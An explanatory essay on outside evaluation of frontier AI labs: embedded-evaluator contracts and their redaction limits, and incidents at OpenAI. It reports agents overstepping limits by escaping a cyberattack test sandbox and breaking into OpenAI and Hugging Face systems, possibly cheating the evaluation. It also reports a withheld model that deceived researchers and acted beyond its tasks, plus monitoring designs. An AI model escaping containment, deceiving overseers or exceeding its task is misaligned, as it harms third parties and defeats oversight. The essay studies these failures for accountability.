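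How much the public learns will depend on the rules for publication. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and OpenAI decides on each request for further access. Transluce can tell readers whether these limits affected its conclusions, and it will send the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

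Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, has similar rights. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

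These contracts partly fill a gap found by Stelling and colleagues, who scored all twelve frameworks 0% on the criterion of not interfering with outside findings. But the contracts cover only a few evaluators for a few months, and the companies have kept a right to redact.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know its conclusions and roughly what is missing, but have to trust its judgement about the rest. This is still better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR publicly disagreed with the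 company about whether its models might have crossed the research threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might require an accountant to decline an audit, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

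The point about authority seems the most serious. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR can still only embarrass the company. Gyges wrote a month before the arrangement began and so could criticize only its design.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because those commitments were weaker than Altman's pledge.

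The four assignments at OpenAI cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors that behaviour. They don't cover protecting model weights from theft, the promise with the weakest public evidence in the White House study. No one will check OpenAI's conduct line by line against its Preparedness Framework either.

Access alone is also not enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

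### Why a quiet record proves little

Even perfect compliance would leave open whether the safeguards prevent harm. Companies wrote their frontier safety frameworks to prevent catastrophes, and in the three years since the first ones appeared, nobody has used a frontier model to cause one on the scale they describe. This is weak evidence that the frameworks work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 2% without the frameworks and 1% with them. The chance of three quiet years is then:

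Without frameworks: 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 94%

With frameworks: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97%

In this example, a record with no major incidents is almost as likely without the frameworks as with them, even though they halve the risk. Smaller incidents are more common, so researchers can learn more from them if companies disclose them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Agents running on the models left the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. The research model carried out most of this activity.

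According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its main safeguard was to run the tests in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from the rest of its infrastructure. OpenAI had switched off certain other safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do.

Developers have a good reason for such tests, because they learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. But a developer may then remove safeguards from its most capable models while asking them to hack something. The isolation has to be strong enough to contain a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

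OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails it uses on models available to customers would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a safeguard that could have raised the alarm, but wasn't using it where it was needed. It is disputed whether the company's Preparedness Framework required more protection for internal use, and California has sued the company over the attack. Either way, a framework that focuses on release gives little protection against an unreleased model.

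In May, agents had already communicated with one another in ways OpenAI hadn't expected, and in early July they caused an outage in an internal system. A company that treated such events as risk indicators, with a fixed response to each, might have stopped the tests before the agents reached anyone else's computers.

People disagree about how to describe what the agents did. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejects the word "rogue". He thinks the agent did what OpenAI had asked and found a way to cheat. OpenAI likewise says that the models were trying to solve the evaluation. On either account, the attack was still harmful to Hugging Face. It would probably still count as a control incident under the definition that NIST and two other agencies published in October,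 because nobody had told the agents to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some work with advanced models that could run code or reach the internet. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the company had introduced stricter isolation and continuous security testing by 18 August. It had also slowed testing and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. It added measures to discourage deception and cheating during this kind of training.

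In the new monitoring system, classifiers look for suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and use of tools. OpenAI designed the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity". This target is close to a proper control indicator because it could be measured. But the 30 minutes start at detection, so if agents misbehaved for three days before the classifiers detected it, an alert 20 minutes later would still meet the target. A limit on the time from the first harmful action to the alert would be harder to meet and would better indicate how much damage agents could do.

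OpenAI also found in its tests that Astra, a model it was then preparing, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack. On 7 August it said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls. Since that level calls for safeguards during development, the pause is one of the few public cases in which a developer appears to have acted on its own threshold before releasing a model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, but customers and regulators have little evidence beyond the company's word that the controls were ready by then.

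Better isolation may not be enough. Researchers told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing the finished model wouldn't have helped either, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators who see a model only shortly before release would have arrived after this attack, which is a strong argument for letting them watch training and internal use, despite the faults of the present agreements.

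### The model that OpenAI did not release

Two months after the attack, OpenAI's internal checks did stop a release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that in tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These faults would be especially serious in a model working unsupervised.

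This is good evidence that OpenAI will, at least sometimes, give up a product for safety. It is less clear that the written framework led to the decision. OpenAI's capability thresholds concern weapons, cyberattack and self-improvement, which cover none of the reported faults. The faults do resemble the behaviour that its disputed safeguards for "High" cyber models are meant to guard against. OpenAI may have been applying that rule or a separate, unpublished standard, and its phrase about "the bar" is consistent with both.

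The decision may also have been easier than it looks. OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that month, so its customers already had something new, and it was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell how strict the bar is from one model that failed. They would need to know how many models passed, and with what results.

Withholding a model from customers also doesn't remove the risk from using it inside the company. The model that did most of the hacking in July had never been released. If OpenAI keeps using GPT-6.1 Astra for its own research, the safeguards around that use matter more than the cancelled launch. In December, Transluce will gain access to at least one internal-only model and may learn something about such safeguards, but its agreement doesn't allow it to publish results about that model.
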